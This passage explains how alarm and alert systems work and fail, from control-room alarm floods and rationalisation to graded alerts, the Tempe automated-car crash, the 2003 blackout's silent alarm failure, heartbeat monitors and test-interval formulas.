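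Two biases affect these averages in opposite directions. The companies could not separate normal running from upsets, so the averages include both and overstate the normal rate. But the records came mainly from consoles that already kept good ones, and these tended to perform better. Because of this second bias, the study shows what rates are possible but is much weaker evidence of typical rates.

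Results for the worst periods were far poorer. Every console had at least one ten-minute period with ten or more alarms. Two never had more than 20 in any such period, but they may not have had a serious upset while the companies were collecting data. At 24 of the 37 consoles, at least one ten-minute period had more than 100 alarms, a rate that the 1999 guide called "very likely to lead to operator abandoning use of the system".

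The researchers also looked for console features associated with a low average rate. They tested 14 candidates with a regression, which estimates the influence of several factors together. Rates were lower where engineers had reviewed more of the alarms, where the automatic control was more sophisticated, and where staff more often identified the most frequent alarms, but higher where many alarms stayed lit. The final model accounted for about half of the variation between consoles.

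Reising and Montgomery were surprised to find that alarm rates were higher at consoles where managers checked the average rate more often. They took this to mean that measuring a problem is not enough without work to correct it. A simpler explanation is that managers check most often where they already have a problem. The data fit both explanations. With 14 candidate factors and only 37 consoles, some of the other associations in the study may be due to chance.

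### Rationalising one alarm

In alarm rationalisation, a team of operators and engineers reviews a plant's alarms one at a time and decides which should exist, using rules the company has already set. The team records the reason for each alarm. On an old plant this record is often missing, and nobody knows why an alarm is there.

Suppose the team is reviewing a high-level alarm on a feed tank. The tank holds 100 cubic metres and is normally half full. Material flows in at 20 cubic metres an hour, and a pump removes it at the same rate. The alarm sounds at 80 cubic metres. At 95, a safety device closes the inlet, which forces the unit upstream to shut down.

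The team first works out what has gone wrong when the alarm sounds. More material is entering the tank than leaving it, probably because the pump has stopped or the outlet is blocked. The operator must open the outlet or start the spare pump, and if neither works, reduce the feed. The tank can take another 15 cubic metres before the inlet closes. At 20 cubic metres an hour, that gives the operator 45 minutes if nothing is leaving, and starting the spare pump takes about ten minutes. If the operator does nothing, the company loses a day's production, and if the safety device also fails, the tank overflows. The team keeps the alarm because the operator has a definite action to take, enough time to take it, and a consequence worth preventing.

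The team then gives the alarm a priority. EEMUA covers methods that use both the severity of the consequence and the time before it happens. An alarm that gives operators 45 minutes to act before a day of production is lost might be medium priority. An alarm about an imminent release of toxic gas would be high priority.

Another alarm on the same tank sounds at 90 cubic metres, when just 15 minutes remain. With so little time left, the team could give it a different action from the first alarm, such as cutting the feed immediately without trying to repair the pump. It would then be worth keeping, at a higher priority than the first, whereas an alarm that only repeated the first one's action would add nothing. A further alarm sounds whenever the spare pump starts. Since the operator starts that pump, the team moves this message to a log.

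The alarm for a stopped pump is harder to decide on. It would sound 90 minutes before the level reached 80 cubic metres, giving the operator more time than the level alarm does, but it covers only one cause. If the outlet valve stuck shut while the pump was still running, the tank would fill without setting off the pump alarm, much as the vessel at Milford Haven filled behind a closed outlet. The team therefore has to keep the level alarm, and should keep the pump alarm only if the operator would use the extra time.

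A full review takes a lot of staff time because a large plant has thousands of alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that existing plants may start with "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat most often and unnecessarily. It recommends a full review if this is not enough, or if the alarm priorities are badly out of proportion. Engineers can estimate how many alarms a proposed change would remove by applying it to the alarms of the past month or year. This test won't show whether the change would hide a serious fault unless one occurred in that period.

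Plants that did this work told Reising and Montgomery that it had greatly reduced their alarm rates. One site's full review cut its average alarm rate by a third, even though it increased the number of configured alarms by nearly a fifth. The number of configured alarms is therefore a poor guide to how often alarms sound. After the review, monthly work on the most frequent alarms brought the site's rate down to about 6 percent of the original in the third year.

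A second site still had high alarm rates after ten years of reviewing its alarms. It cut its average rate by about 75 percent in six months once staff began to monitor and fix the most frequent alarms, but rates were still high after major upsets. Fixing a faulty switch that sets off an alarm 200 times a day lowers the average, but it doesn't reduce the hundred different alarms that follow a failed compressor.

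### Processing alarms, and what it can hide

After a review, each remaining alarm is justified on its own. To prevent a flood, the system must also withhold or rearrange some alarms depending on the circumstances, and every method of doing this can withhold an alarm the operator needs.

If the level in the feed tank ripples between 79 and 81 cubic metres, an alarm set at 80 will start and stop repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. A deadband of three cubic metres prevents this by keeping the alarm active until the level falls below 77. The drawback is that a second failure may not trigger a new sound. If the operator restarts a failed pump and it fails again when the level has sunk only to 78, the alarm doesn't sound again because it never cleared.

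**Delay.** The system can also wait, say for 30 seconds, to see whether a reading returns to normal before it raises an alarm. As in hospitals, this removes brief alarms but delays the rest. Thirty seconds hardly matters for a tank that takes 45 minutes to reach its trip point, but it could be most of the time available to respond to a compressor problem. A pressure surge that lasts 20 seconds may damage a pipe without raising an alarm.

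Designers can group related alarms, so that six cooling pumps, for example, share one that reads "cooling fault". The operator sees one line instead of as many as six, but has to open another screen to learn which pump has failed. If one pump is out for repair, the group alarm may already be lit, and a second failure changes nothing on the display. Designers can prevent this by making the alarm sound again for each new fault in the group, though this brings back some of the operator's workload.

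Control rooms can reduce floods by suppressing alarms that are normal for the plant's current state. Low flow is an emergency in a running unit but normal in one that has shut down, so software can recognise the shutdown and hide the alarms that go with it. This addresses floods more directly than a deadband or a delay. As with the pump sensors, it adds a second piece of evidence, which can also be wrong. At Three Mile Island, the signal behind the valve light was misleading. Software using that signal would have treated the valve as closed and might have hidden alarms about the leak as normal effects of a shutdown.

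**Shelving** lets an operator silence a nuisance alarm and remove it from the list for a limited time. Suppose the operator shelves the tank's level alarm at five in the morning because of a faulty sensor, and a colleague takes over at six. If the tank fills at seven, the colleague gets no alarm and may not know why. The time limit helps only if it is shorter than the time a fault takes to cause harm.

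During a flood, the system may automatically show only the more important alarms, which is called **load shedding**. The choice of alarms then depends entirely on priorities that a team assigned in a meeting, usually by considering each alarm alone. Load shedding can therefore hide a low-priority alarm that is the first sign of a second, unrelated fault.

A first-out display marks whichever alarm in a group came first, on the assumption that it is closest to the cause. The assumption fails if the faulty part has no alarm, or if a distant sensor reacts faster than a nearby one. Causal analysis, which Bainbridge recommended under the name "alarm analysis", is meant to identify the cause more reliably by using a map of how faults spread through the plant. It can still miss a second fault. If the coolant pump stops and a valve in the same pipe is also stuck, the software can attribute the low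 flow to the pump alone, and the operator then starts the spare pump without restoring the flow.

All of these methods except the delay work best when the plant has a single fault that its engineers foresaw. They are most likely to mislead operators when there are two faults, or when an instrument is wrong, as at Three Mile Island. As a precaution, control rooms can keep hidden alarms where the operator can find them. EEMUA's guidance covers the display of shelved and suppressed alarms, a full alarm list, and rules for who may authorise suppression. An operator may not have time to check a second list during an upset, but a colleague or supervisor can use it to look for alarms missing from the main display.

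### Do fewer alarms help people notice more?

At 49 seconds each, the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have taken one person more than three and a half hours to deal with. Two operators could have dealt with about 27 in eleven minutes. If they had picked alarms at random, each alarm would have had about a 10 percent chance of getting a response, and halving the number of alarms would have doubled that chance.

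Operators do not pick alarms at random, though. The IChemE Safety Centre expects them to abandon the alarms in a bad flood and look for the cause another way. An experienced operator might find the fault as quickly from the pressure and level trends as from a shorter alarm list. In that case, reducing the number of alarms would make the work less unpleasant but would not improve detection much, unless the reduction was large enough for the operator to start using the alarms again.

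The results from industrial sites do not settle this, because the sites only counted alarms. Reising and Montgomery report one comparison that comes closer. One site had two new units whose alarms engineers had fully reviewed, and two older units of the same types whose alarms had received little or no review. The older units had up to seven times the alarm rate, even though they ran steadily and one of the new units shut down completely during its three months of data. The older units also had two to three times as many bursts of more than ten alarms. But the units also differed in age and equipment, and the site did not report whether operators of the new units caught faults sooner.

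In the hospital trial of a lower oxygen limit, alarms fell but patients were short of oxygen more often, so the number of alarms alone is not a good measure of success. A plant could also reduce its alarms by moving its limits closer to the point of danger, and its monthly report would show this mistake as an improvement.

A training simulator could separate the two effects. Researchers would give crews the same upsets with and without alarm processing, and measure how long they took to find the cause and how often they chose the right action. Some upsets should include a second fault whose alarms resemble the effects of the first. Processing might well help crews find the first fault but slow them in finding the second. That could still be worthwhile in a plant where single faults are far more common, but the owner would need to know the size of both effects to decide.

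## What an alert must say, and how much time it must leave

A shorter list of alarms helps operators only if each alarm gives them enough information and time to act. The Philadelphia nurses' text messages often gave a room number but didn't indicate whether the child's heart had stopped or a sensor had slipped off.

An alert can attract attention, locate the problem, show how likely the problem is to be real, and help someone choose what to do about it. Stanton wrote in *Alarm initiated activities* that alarm systems in a range of industries appeared to emphasise detecting a single event over considering what the alarm meant for the operator's task. Such systems attract attention but leave much of the rest to the operator.

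### Pointing to the wrong place

Some baggage scanners draw a red frame on the X-ray image around anything that might be explosive, and the screener decides whether it is a bomb. Sometimes the frame surrounds something harmless while a knife lies elsewhere in the bag, which researchers call a miscue.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested the effect of miscues on 99 professional screeners. Each screener examined 534 images of bags, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The simulated detector correctly framed 48 of the bombs and drew 32 mistaken frames. For one group, all the mistaken frames were in bags with no prohibited items. For another, they were all in bags with a gun or a knife, and for a third, they were split evenly between the two kinds of bag.

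Screeners in the two groups with miscues missed roughly eight percentage points more of the knives than screeners in the group without them. Guns are easier to see, and the results for them were less clear. All three groups found at least 90 percent of the bombs, including most of those that the detector had missed.

The screeners recognised many of the miscues as mistakes but still missed guns and knives in those bags. In the group where every mistaken frame was a miscue, every framed bag held something prohibited. The screeners had not been told this, but they could have caught every gun and knife in the framed bags by rejecting them all. Huegli and colleagues suggested that a miscue may lead people to stop searching too soon. They recommended sending every framed bag to a second search, while the first screener still looks for anything the detector did not mark. They also expected miscues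 to do more harm at real checkpoints, where threats are much rarer than in the experiment.

### Recommending an action

Drawing on a 1981 work by Thompson, Bainbridge wrote that a computer could advise an operator on the underlying cause of a problem, its relative importance, the actions available, and how to carry them out. She had reservations about all four kinds of advice, because people who follow advice react more slowly, and their actions fit together less well, than if they had worked out the sequence themselves. They also get no practice in thinking about the process. She argued that if operators only have to carry out an instruction, the computer could equally well operate a more reliable device directly.

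She also thought written procedures were inadequate for unfamiliar events, because they cannot cover every possibility and operators have to fill in the gaps. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

An alert's advice can also be dangerous. The hospital software that Hauskrecht and colleagues built to find unusual treatment decisions once recommended continuing heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for a patient two days after heart surgery. Patients normally receive heparin at that stage, but this one had gone back to surgery because of persistent bleeding. This was recorded only in the written progress notes, which the software did not use. A doctor who treated the alert as an instruction could have made the bleeding worse. If the alert had also given its reason, such as "usual after this operation,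 but no current order", a doctor who knew about the bleeding could have dismissed it more easily.

### Graded alerts

A graded alert shows how likely it is that the failure is real, unlike a plant's priority levels, which reflect severity and urgency.

Suppose the company with the vibration sensors uses two of its thresholds at once. A reading above the 1 percent threshold raises a warning, or an alarm if it is also above the stricter 0.001 percent threshold. In a million checks, the alarms would include 3.8 failing pumps and 10 healthy ones, so 28 percent would be true. The warnings would include 5.7 failing pumps and 9,990 healthy ones, so about 1 in 1,750 would be true. The second threshold doesn't make the sensor any better, but technicians could visit the pumps with alarms immediately and those with warnings on their next round.

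Most of the failures the sensor catches would still be among the warnings. If technicians learned to ignore warnings altogether, the company would be no better off than with the strict threshold alone, which misses six in ten failures.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz introduced the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Their volunteers did a tracking task while judging whether a set of numbers indicated a signal. An automatic monitor helped by showing how likely a signal was. Volunteers made better decisions with this graded display than with an ordinary alarm, but only when their workload was high. The experiment had just four participants, so it demonstrated the idea but did little to test it.

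In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) tried a larger version with 60 volunteers in a simulated chemical plant. The volunteers had to order chemicals and decide whether to repair containers of the finished product. An automatic system inspected a new container every eight seconds, and roughly three containers in ten were faulty. For half the volunteers, the system raised the same red alert for 68 of the 100 containers. For the others, it divided those 68 alerts into 16 red alarms, of which 14 were true, and 52 amber warnings, of which about 15 were true. Half of each group could also open a picture of the container and check it before deciding.

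| Type of alert | Repaired at once when no check was possible | Repaired at once when a check was possible | Checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single grade | 67% | 1% | 92% |
| Amber warning | 31% | 1% | 92% |
| Red alarm | 99% | 63% | 37% |

When volunteers could not check, those with graded alerts made fewer wrong decisions. When they could check, both groups made similarly few mistakes. People with graded alerts also completed more orders correctly, probably because they spent less time on doubtful alerts. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, had similarly found that people given likelihood information may respond to fewer alerts overall but are more likely to respond to the true ones.

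In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, grading the alerts shifted the cry-wolf effect to the warnings instead of removing it. Volunteers who could not check whether a warning was true responded to about the same share of warnings as were true, much as most of Bliss's volunteers had done with ordinary alarms. They lost points by doing this, because a needless repair and a missed fault carried the same penalty. Ignoring all 52 warnings would have led to about 15 mistakes, and responding to a random 31 percent of them would have led to about 22.

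Manzey's laboratory later compared graded alerts with a single alarm at a stricter threshold, again giving people no way to check the alerts. People using the strict alarm missed the fewest faults, even though the alarm system itself missed more faults than the others. About 69 percent of its alarms were true, compared with 43 percent of alerts from the lenient systems, and people probably ignored fewer of them. Three levels of alert also helped people tell true alerts from false ones, but two levels did not clearly help. The cockpit experiments in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found no advantage for graded alerts.

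About 30 percent of containers in the Berlin experiments had faults, so the results don't show that a strict single alarm is best for rare failures. On the pumps, technicians cannot respond to the many failures that the strict threshold misses. Graded warnings may be more useful there, if someone has the time and an easy way to check them.

An alert's grade must also indicate how useful the alert is. In the hospital study by Hauskrecht and colleagues, doctors judged more of the higher-scoring alerts to be useful, but the score was only a moderate guide. A randomly chosen useful alert had a higher score than a randomly chosen useless one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Some of this weakness may come from the doctors' judgements, because pairs of doctors who reviewed the same alerts agreed on only 59 to 80 percent of them.

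### Ranking instead of alerting

A system that can score its alerts can also drop the threshold and sort cases from most to least suspicious. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University did this after its alerts had failed. The group collects American public health data, such as counts of cases and hospital admissions, and its reviewers look for outbreaks and reporting errors in up to five million data points a day.

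The group first tried an alert for any value unusually far from its recent average, which produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. Combining alerts into batches hid important events, because nobody could tell in advance whether to group them by place, disease measure or something else. Reviewers abandoned the alerts and inspected the data by hand, guided by intuition and the news. They missed events, especially in smaller regions and in measures not at the top of the screen.

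There were too many alerts, and they all looked equally important, so reviewers could not decide which to read first. When a batch contained nothing interesting, they couldn't tell whether it was a quiet day or someone had set the threshold badly.

The new system scores each data point by how far it departs from what the group expects, and lists the most surprising data streams first. A reviewer works down the list and stops when the remaining entries no longer seem worth checking. The group also added filters, a map of where unusual values clustered, and a display of how each score had changed as health departments revised their data.

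In a three-month evaluation, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as they had by manual inspection. The abstract gives the baseline as "traditional alert-based methods", but the reviewers had already given up on alerts. They were five times as fast as with an earlier, bare version of the ranked list, so ranking alone seems to have made them about eleven times as fast as manual inspection, and the better screens seem to have accounted for the rest. Reviewers recorded as many as 49 events in a session, compared with one or two by hand.

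Only three reviewers did this work, and reviewers were also on the team that designed the system. Joshi and colleagues did not count the events that the ranking placed too low for anyone to see, so their results show that reviewers worked much faster, but not what share of important events they caught.

Ranking does not make a detector more accurate. If the pump company ranked its million checks by vibration and sent technicians to the top 106 pumps, they would find about six of the ten failing ones, the same as with a threshold that produced 100 false alerts. But a ranking lets the company visit 50 pumps on a busy day and 500 on a quiet one without changing any settings.

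A ranked list also doesn't alert anyone. Delphi's reviewers check the data routinely, and an unusual hospital count can usually wait until they do. An urgent failure, such as a stopped heart, still needs an alert even if the hospital ranks the rest, because staff might not open the list in time.

### The time budget

An alert arrives in time only if

time from the first detectable sign to harm > time to raise the alert + notice it + understand it + decide + act.

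The time to act includes the time the action takes to have an effect. To avoid a collision, a driver has to brake while there is still enough road for the car to stop.

Much of the time available to respond can pass before an alarm sounds. The feed tank's high-level alarm, for example, sounds 90 minutes after the pump stops and 45 minutes before the inlet closes, so two-thirds of that time has gone.

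Many ways of reducing false alarms also take time. For example, the repeated check in Hauskrecht and colleagues' software could delay an alert by up to a day. That may be acceptable for a forgotten thyroid drug, but they acknowledged that daily intervals might not work well for faster-acting drugs such as epinephrine, which doctors give in emergencies.

An average response time is a poor basis for deciding how much time an alert must leave, because half of all responses may be slower. The Philadelphia intensive care nurses had a median response time of 1.6 minutes, but they took more than 18 minutes to respond to one alarm in ten. If patients could be harmed after five minutes, a hospital that planned around the median would reach many of them too late.

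Bainbridge warned that automatic control "can 'camouflage' system failure" by correcting for its effects until it no longer can. Suppose the outlet of the feed tank slowly clogs and a controller speeds up the pump to compensate. The level stays normal for days, then rises quickly once the pump reaches full speed. An alarm on the level would leave operators little time to respond, whereas an alarm on the pump's unusual speed could go off days earlier. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual movements in the variables they control, and to make their own failures obvious.

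### How fast the response must be

Bainbridge chose who or what should respond according to how much time was available. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she thought the system should do it automatically. The harder cases were processes that are complex or expensive to shut down, and those that someone has to stabilise because they cannot simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight.

If operators can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening, they can shut it down by hand. An alert for this kind of failure should help them find the cause.

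With less time, operators may be able to "buy time" with responses practised until they take little thought. Bainbridge wrote that this requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and designers who understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. If the response requires more actions than one person can make in the time, the system should carry out some of them and leave the rest to a highly practised operator. The alert has to show which practised response is needed, because there is no time to diagnose the fault.

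Some failures develop within a few seconds and without warning, and Bainbridge gave a pressurised-water nuclear reactor as an example. Even an operator who had followed the process closely could not help, so a reliable automatic response is necessary, however expensive. She wrote that the process "should not be built" if engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

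Bainbridge did not give a number of seconds at which practised responses stop being enough, and no single number would suit every task. Her classes still help designers see when an alert is inadequate. An alert costs less than a dependable automatic response, but it cannot replace one if the person cannot act before the harm occurs.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the system. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

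The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It never identified her as a pedestrian. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the system to hold back emergency braking for one second at that point, because the company feared that false alarms would cause needless, violent manoeuvres. The system began to slow the car and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

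The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor. Uber had also disabled the car maker's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

An attentive operator might well have seen Herzberg and braked without any alert. But the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any operator to use. At about 45 miles an hour, the car travelled only four metres in that time.

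Research on how quickly drivers take over suggests that an average driver would have needed the alert about four seconds before the impact. In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds between the need or request to take over and the driver's first response. At 45 miles an hour, a car covers about 54 metres in that time and needs roughly another 29 to stop with hard braking on a dry road.

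That would have left the system about a second and a half after its first detection to determine that Herzberg was in danger, and its classification of her was still unsettled at that point. An alert for every unidentified object near the road would have sounded far too often for the operator to take seriously. Even an alert at the first detection would have been too late for a driver who took longer than about 4.2 seconds to brake.

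By the time the system recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, only an automatic response could have made a difference. Under the same assumptions, hard braking from that moment would have slowed the car to roughly 18 miles an hour. This was the kind of failure Bainbridge described, one that leaves only seconds to respond, but Uber had delayed the automatic response and relied on a person who could not act in time.

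### Looking without understanding

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the request used sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They were slower when holding a device or doing another task that required looking away from the road. Designers therefore can't assume that the average of 2.7 seconds will hold in every situation. Conditions that raised the average also tended to make drivers' times vary more, so the slowest drivers would need much more time. A first touch of the brake or wheel also doesn't show that the driver has understood the situation.

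Victor, Tivesten, Gustavsson and colleagues (2018) examined that last problem in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. They had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation would not avoid. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Still, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle.

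Those drivers were looking at the obstacle. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had not understood they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. A general warning chime might have done little more than direct their eyes to something they were already watching. A message that the car was not going to brake would have supplied the missing fact, but the automation would have had to detect its own failure in time.

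## Noticing that the alarm system has failed

When a car's warning chime stays silent, either the car is handling the situation or it has failed to detect the danger. Silence from any alarm system is ambiguous in this way, because an alarm that has stopped working is as silent as a working one when nothing is wrong.

Operators can sometimes tell a failed alarm system from a quiet one if alarms are frequent. Suppose an operator gets one alarm every ten minutes on average. If alarms arrived independently, only about one hour in 400 would pass without any, so a quiet hour would be a good reason to check the system. Real alarms come in bursts, so quiet hours are more common and are weaker evidence of a failure. When an alarm sounds only once in five years, a quiet hour is no evidence of a failure. Removing needless alarms is worthwhile, but it makes a failed alarm system harder to notice.

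Bainbridge left open who would notice that an alarm system had failed. In 2003, control room staff at an Ohio electricity company took about an hour and a half to notice that theirs had.

### The 2003 blackout

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a power failure that began on FirstEnergy's network in Ohio spread to eight American states and part of Canada and left 50 million people without electricity. FirstEnergy's operators relied on a computer system to collect readings from power lines and sound an alarm when something changed. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), a joint US-Canadian task force listed the silent failure of these alarms among the direct causes of the blackout.

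Two processes in the software had gained permission to change the same data at the same time. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. New readings accumulated unprocessed until the computer hosting the program failed too.

| Time | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm program stalls soon after | Probably nobody |
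| 14:20–14:25 | Some terminals at remote sites stop working | Computer staff, by automatic page; operators, by telephone |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility, AEP, calls about a shared line that switched off and on again at 14:27 | An operator, who dismisses the report |
| 14:41 | The main server fails and its programs move to a backup | Computer staff, by automatic page |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails | Computer staff, by automatic page |
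| 15:05 | The first of three major lines touches a tree and shuts off | Nobody in the control room |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarm program stays frozen | Nobody; the staff believe they have fixed the problem |
| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and shuts off | A tree-trimming crew working nearby |
| 15:41 | The third major line shuts off for good | AEP, which tells FirstEnergy |
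| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working | Both groups |

The operators worked without alarms for about 88 minutes before one of them reported the problem. A log entry for 14:14 mentions the loss of alarms, but the operator may have written it later, and investigators found no sign that anyone passed the information on.

FirstEnergy's computers were still collecting accurate readings for most of this time and sending them to neighbouring companies. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have searched the screens by hand, though this would have been slow. Instead, they took the silence to mean that the network was healthy. While both servers were down, the pens on the control room's paper charts drew flat lines, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed. This fits Bainbridge's remark that people can log numbers without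 noticing what they are.

Several people outside the control room called with information that contradicted the screens. The investigators counted three calls from AEP between 14:35 and 15:45. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant reported what looked like line failures nearby, and FirstEnergy's eastern control centre asked about possible failures. At 15:36 the regional coordinator, MISO, called about an overload. The operators compared AEP's reports with the actual state of the switches only after AEP told them that a line had shut off and stayed off.

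### What the alarm failure did and did not cause

The three lines shut off because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, not because the alarms had failed. The first was carrying only 44 percent of its rated load. FirstEnergy had also failed to study how vulnerable the Cleveland and Akron area was to falling voltage. MISO, which should have provided a second view of the network, was without its own analysis software for most of the afternoon.

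Because the alarms were dead, the operators did not learn that the first two lines had failed while there was still time to act. Just before the first line failed, the network could have withstood the loss of any one of more than 800 pieces of equipment. Afterwards it could not, and the operators needed to make it secure again. FirstEnergy was supplying roughly 12,000 megawatts, and investigators simulated switching off 500 or 1,000 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41. This might not have saved the third line, which was already touching a tree, but the simulations indicated that it would have kept the next major line in service. Working alarms would have given the operators a chance to do this, though FirstEnergy had no effective plan for it and had not trained them adequately for emergencies.

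Others objected to blaming the software. GE Energy (2004), which supplied the system, said in a February 2004 statement that operators still had access to accurate information. That is largely true, but they had no reason to look for it. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which set standards for the industry, argued in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that the causes were decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, not events such as "the alarm processor failed". On that view, the relevant failure was that FirstEnergy had no procedure for keeping operators informed about whether their monitoring tools worked. The company had reason to want one, since its alarm program had failed before, in other ways.

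### A heartbeat

Alarm software can send a short signal, called a heartbeat, to a separate monitor at regular intervals. For example, it might send one every ten seconds, and the monitor would sound an alert if 30 seconds passed without one, so that operators wouldn't be reassured by the silence of a stalled program. FirstEnergy had nothing like this for its alarm program. A suitable heartbeat would have let the monitor alert operators within about a minute of the stall, about 50 minutes before the first major line failed.

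However, the heartbeat must come from the part of the program that processes the alarms. If another part sends it, the signal can continue after the alarms have stopped. A program in an endless loop is still running, and FirstEnergy's staff checked at 15:08 and found all the expected processes running while the alarms stayed frozen. A better design sends each heartbeat only after the software has finished a round of checking its readings.

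A heartbeat signal shows at most that the software is processing its readings. The signal continues even if a sensor is stuck at a safe value, someone has set the threshold too high, or the control room loudspeaker is unplugged.

The warning must also reach the people who depend on the alarms. FirstEnergy's computers paged the computer staff when the servers failed, but the staff did not tell the control room.

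NERC now requires grid operators to have a monitor of this kind. Its reliability standard *TOP-010-1(i)* calls for evidence that the monitor notifies the operators themselves when the alarm processor fails. An earlier draft required the monitor to be "independent", but NERC removed the word for clarity. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains that the monitor may be part of the same system as long as it does not fail when the alarm processor does.

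### A test from end to end

A scheduled test can check parts of the alarm system that a heartbeat misses. To test the high-level alarm on a feed tank, a technician raises the liquid above the alarm limit and checks that the right alarm sounds at the operator's desk. This tests the sensor, wiring, threshold, software and loudspeaker together. Feeding a false reading into the software is easier but doesn't test the sensor. A team that runs an AI monitor can do a similar test by showing the monitor a known violation.

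At FirstEnergy, such a test after the 15:08 restart would have shown that the alarms were still not working. The computer staff checked that the server was running but did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

A test cannot reveal a failure that happens the next day or only under conditions the test does not reproduce. GE's engineers took about eight weeks to find the fault in the alarm program and had to slow the software down to reproduce it. A GE manager told The Register that the software had previously run for more than three million hours without triggering the fault.

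This record of three million hours without a failure rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about one in a million hours. More than 100 utilities used the software. If each ran one copy continuously, they would accumulate nearly 900,000 hours a year, so the record was compatible with almost one such failure a year among them.

Testing and repair can also leave a monitor switched off. On the day of the blackout, an analyst at MISO turned off the timer that automatically ran the software for estimating the network's state, so that he could correct an error. He fixed the error but forgot to turn the timer back on before going to lunch. Someone discovered the mistake at about 14:40, but an outdated line status kept the software from working until 15:41. If the analyst had tested the automatic mode before he left, as well as running the software manually, he would have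 found that the timer was off.

### A second sensor or an outside report

A tank could have two level sensors, a float on the surface and a pressure gauge at the bottom. If the float sticks, the readings diverge, and software can raise an alert. With only two sensors, the operator may not know which one is wrong. The comparison also fails if both sensors are wrong in the same direction, or if the alarm program that receives both readings has frozen.

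Reports from outside can reveal a failure anywhere in the alarm system, because the people making them do not depend on it. But those people see only part of the plant or network, and their own monitoring may be faulty. For example, MISO's alarm system registered switches opening on FirstEnergy's network, but MISO's operators had to look up which line each switch belonged to, and they missed the alarms.

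The recipient also has to take a conflicting report seriously. FirstEnergy's operators trusted their own screens and thought the callers were probably mistaken. A control room could instead require a quick test of the alarm system whenever a credible caller reports an event that should have set off an alarm. This would take little time even if most callers turned out to be wrong.

### How long a dead alarm stays unnoticed

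Engineers can estimate how much of the time an alarm will be out of action without anyone knowing. Suppose it fails undetected at a constant low rate r, and a complete test every T hours finds and corrects any failure. The chance that it has failed by time t after a test is about rt. This chance rises steadily from zero to rT, so its average over the interval is

unavailability ≈ rT / 2.

*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives this formula for safety equipment and uses an example with two failures per million hours (r = 0.000002) and one test a year (T = 8,760 hours). With these values, the alarm is unavailable 0.88 percent of the time, or about 77 hours a year. This is an average over many alarms. In a given year, more than 98 percent of them keep working, and the rest stay broken for about six months on average before the test.

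Monthly testing reduces the average to about 6 hours a year. A heartbeat works better for the failures it can catch, because the alarm is out of action only during the repair and the operators know to watch more closely in the meantime.

The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, from a maker of control equipment, adds a term for faults that the test does not cover. If the test covers a share c of them, and the rest stay hidden for the alarm's whole life of L hours, then

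unavailability ≈ crT / 2 + (1 − c)rL / 2.

Suppose the yearly test covers 90 percent of faults and the alarm stays in service for 20 years. The alarm is then unavailable about 2.5 percent of the time on average, or 223 hours a year, nearly three times as much as with a complete test. Running the same test every month reduces this only to about 159 hours, because repeating the test doesn't find the faults it misses. A complete yearly test would therefore reduce unavailability more than running the incomplete test every month.

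### Two alarms with a shared cause

The company could install a second alarm, so that the operator gets a warning if either one works. If the two fail independently and technicians test them at the same time, both are dead for a share of the time equal to

(rT)² / 3,

which is about 0.01 percent, or less than an hour a year. The second alarm appears to make the protection about 86 times as good.

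But one cause can disable both alarms. The same technician may set both thresholds wrongly, or the same power supply may fail. Engineers often call the share of failures that come from such common causes β. The time when both alarms are dead is then about

[(1 − β)rT]² / 3 + βrT / 2.

The second term treats the shared cause as a single component whose failure disables both alarms. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives a fuller formula from an international safety standard. That formula has a similar term and also allows for repair time.

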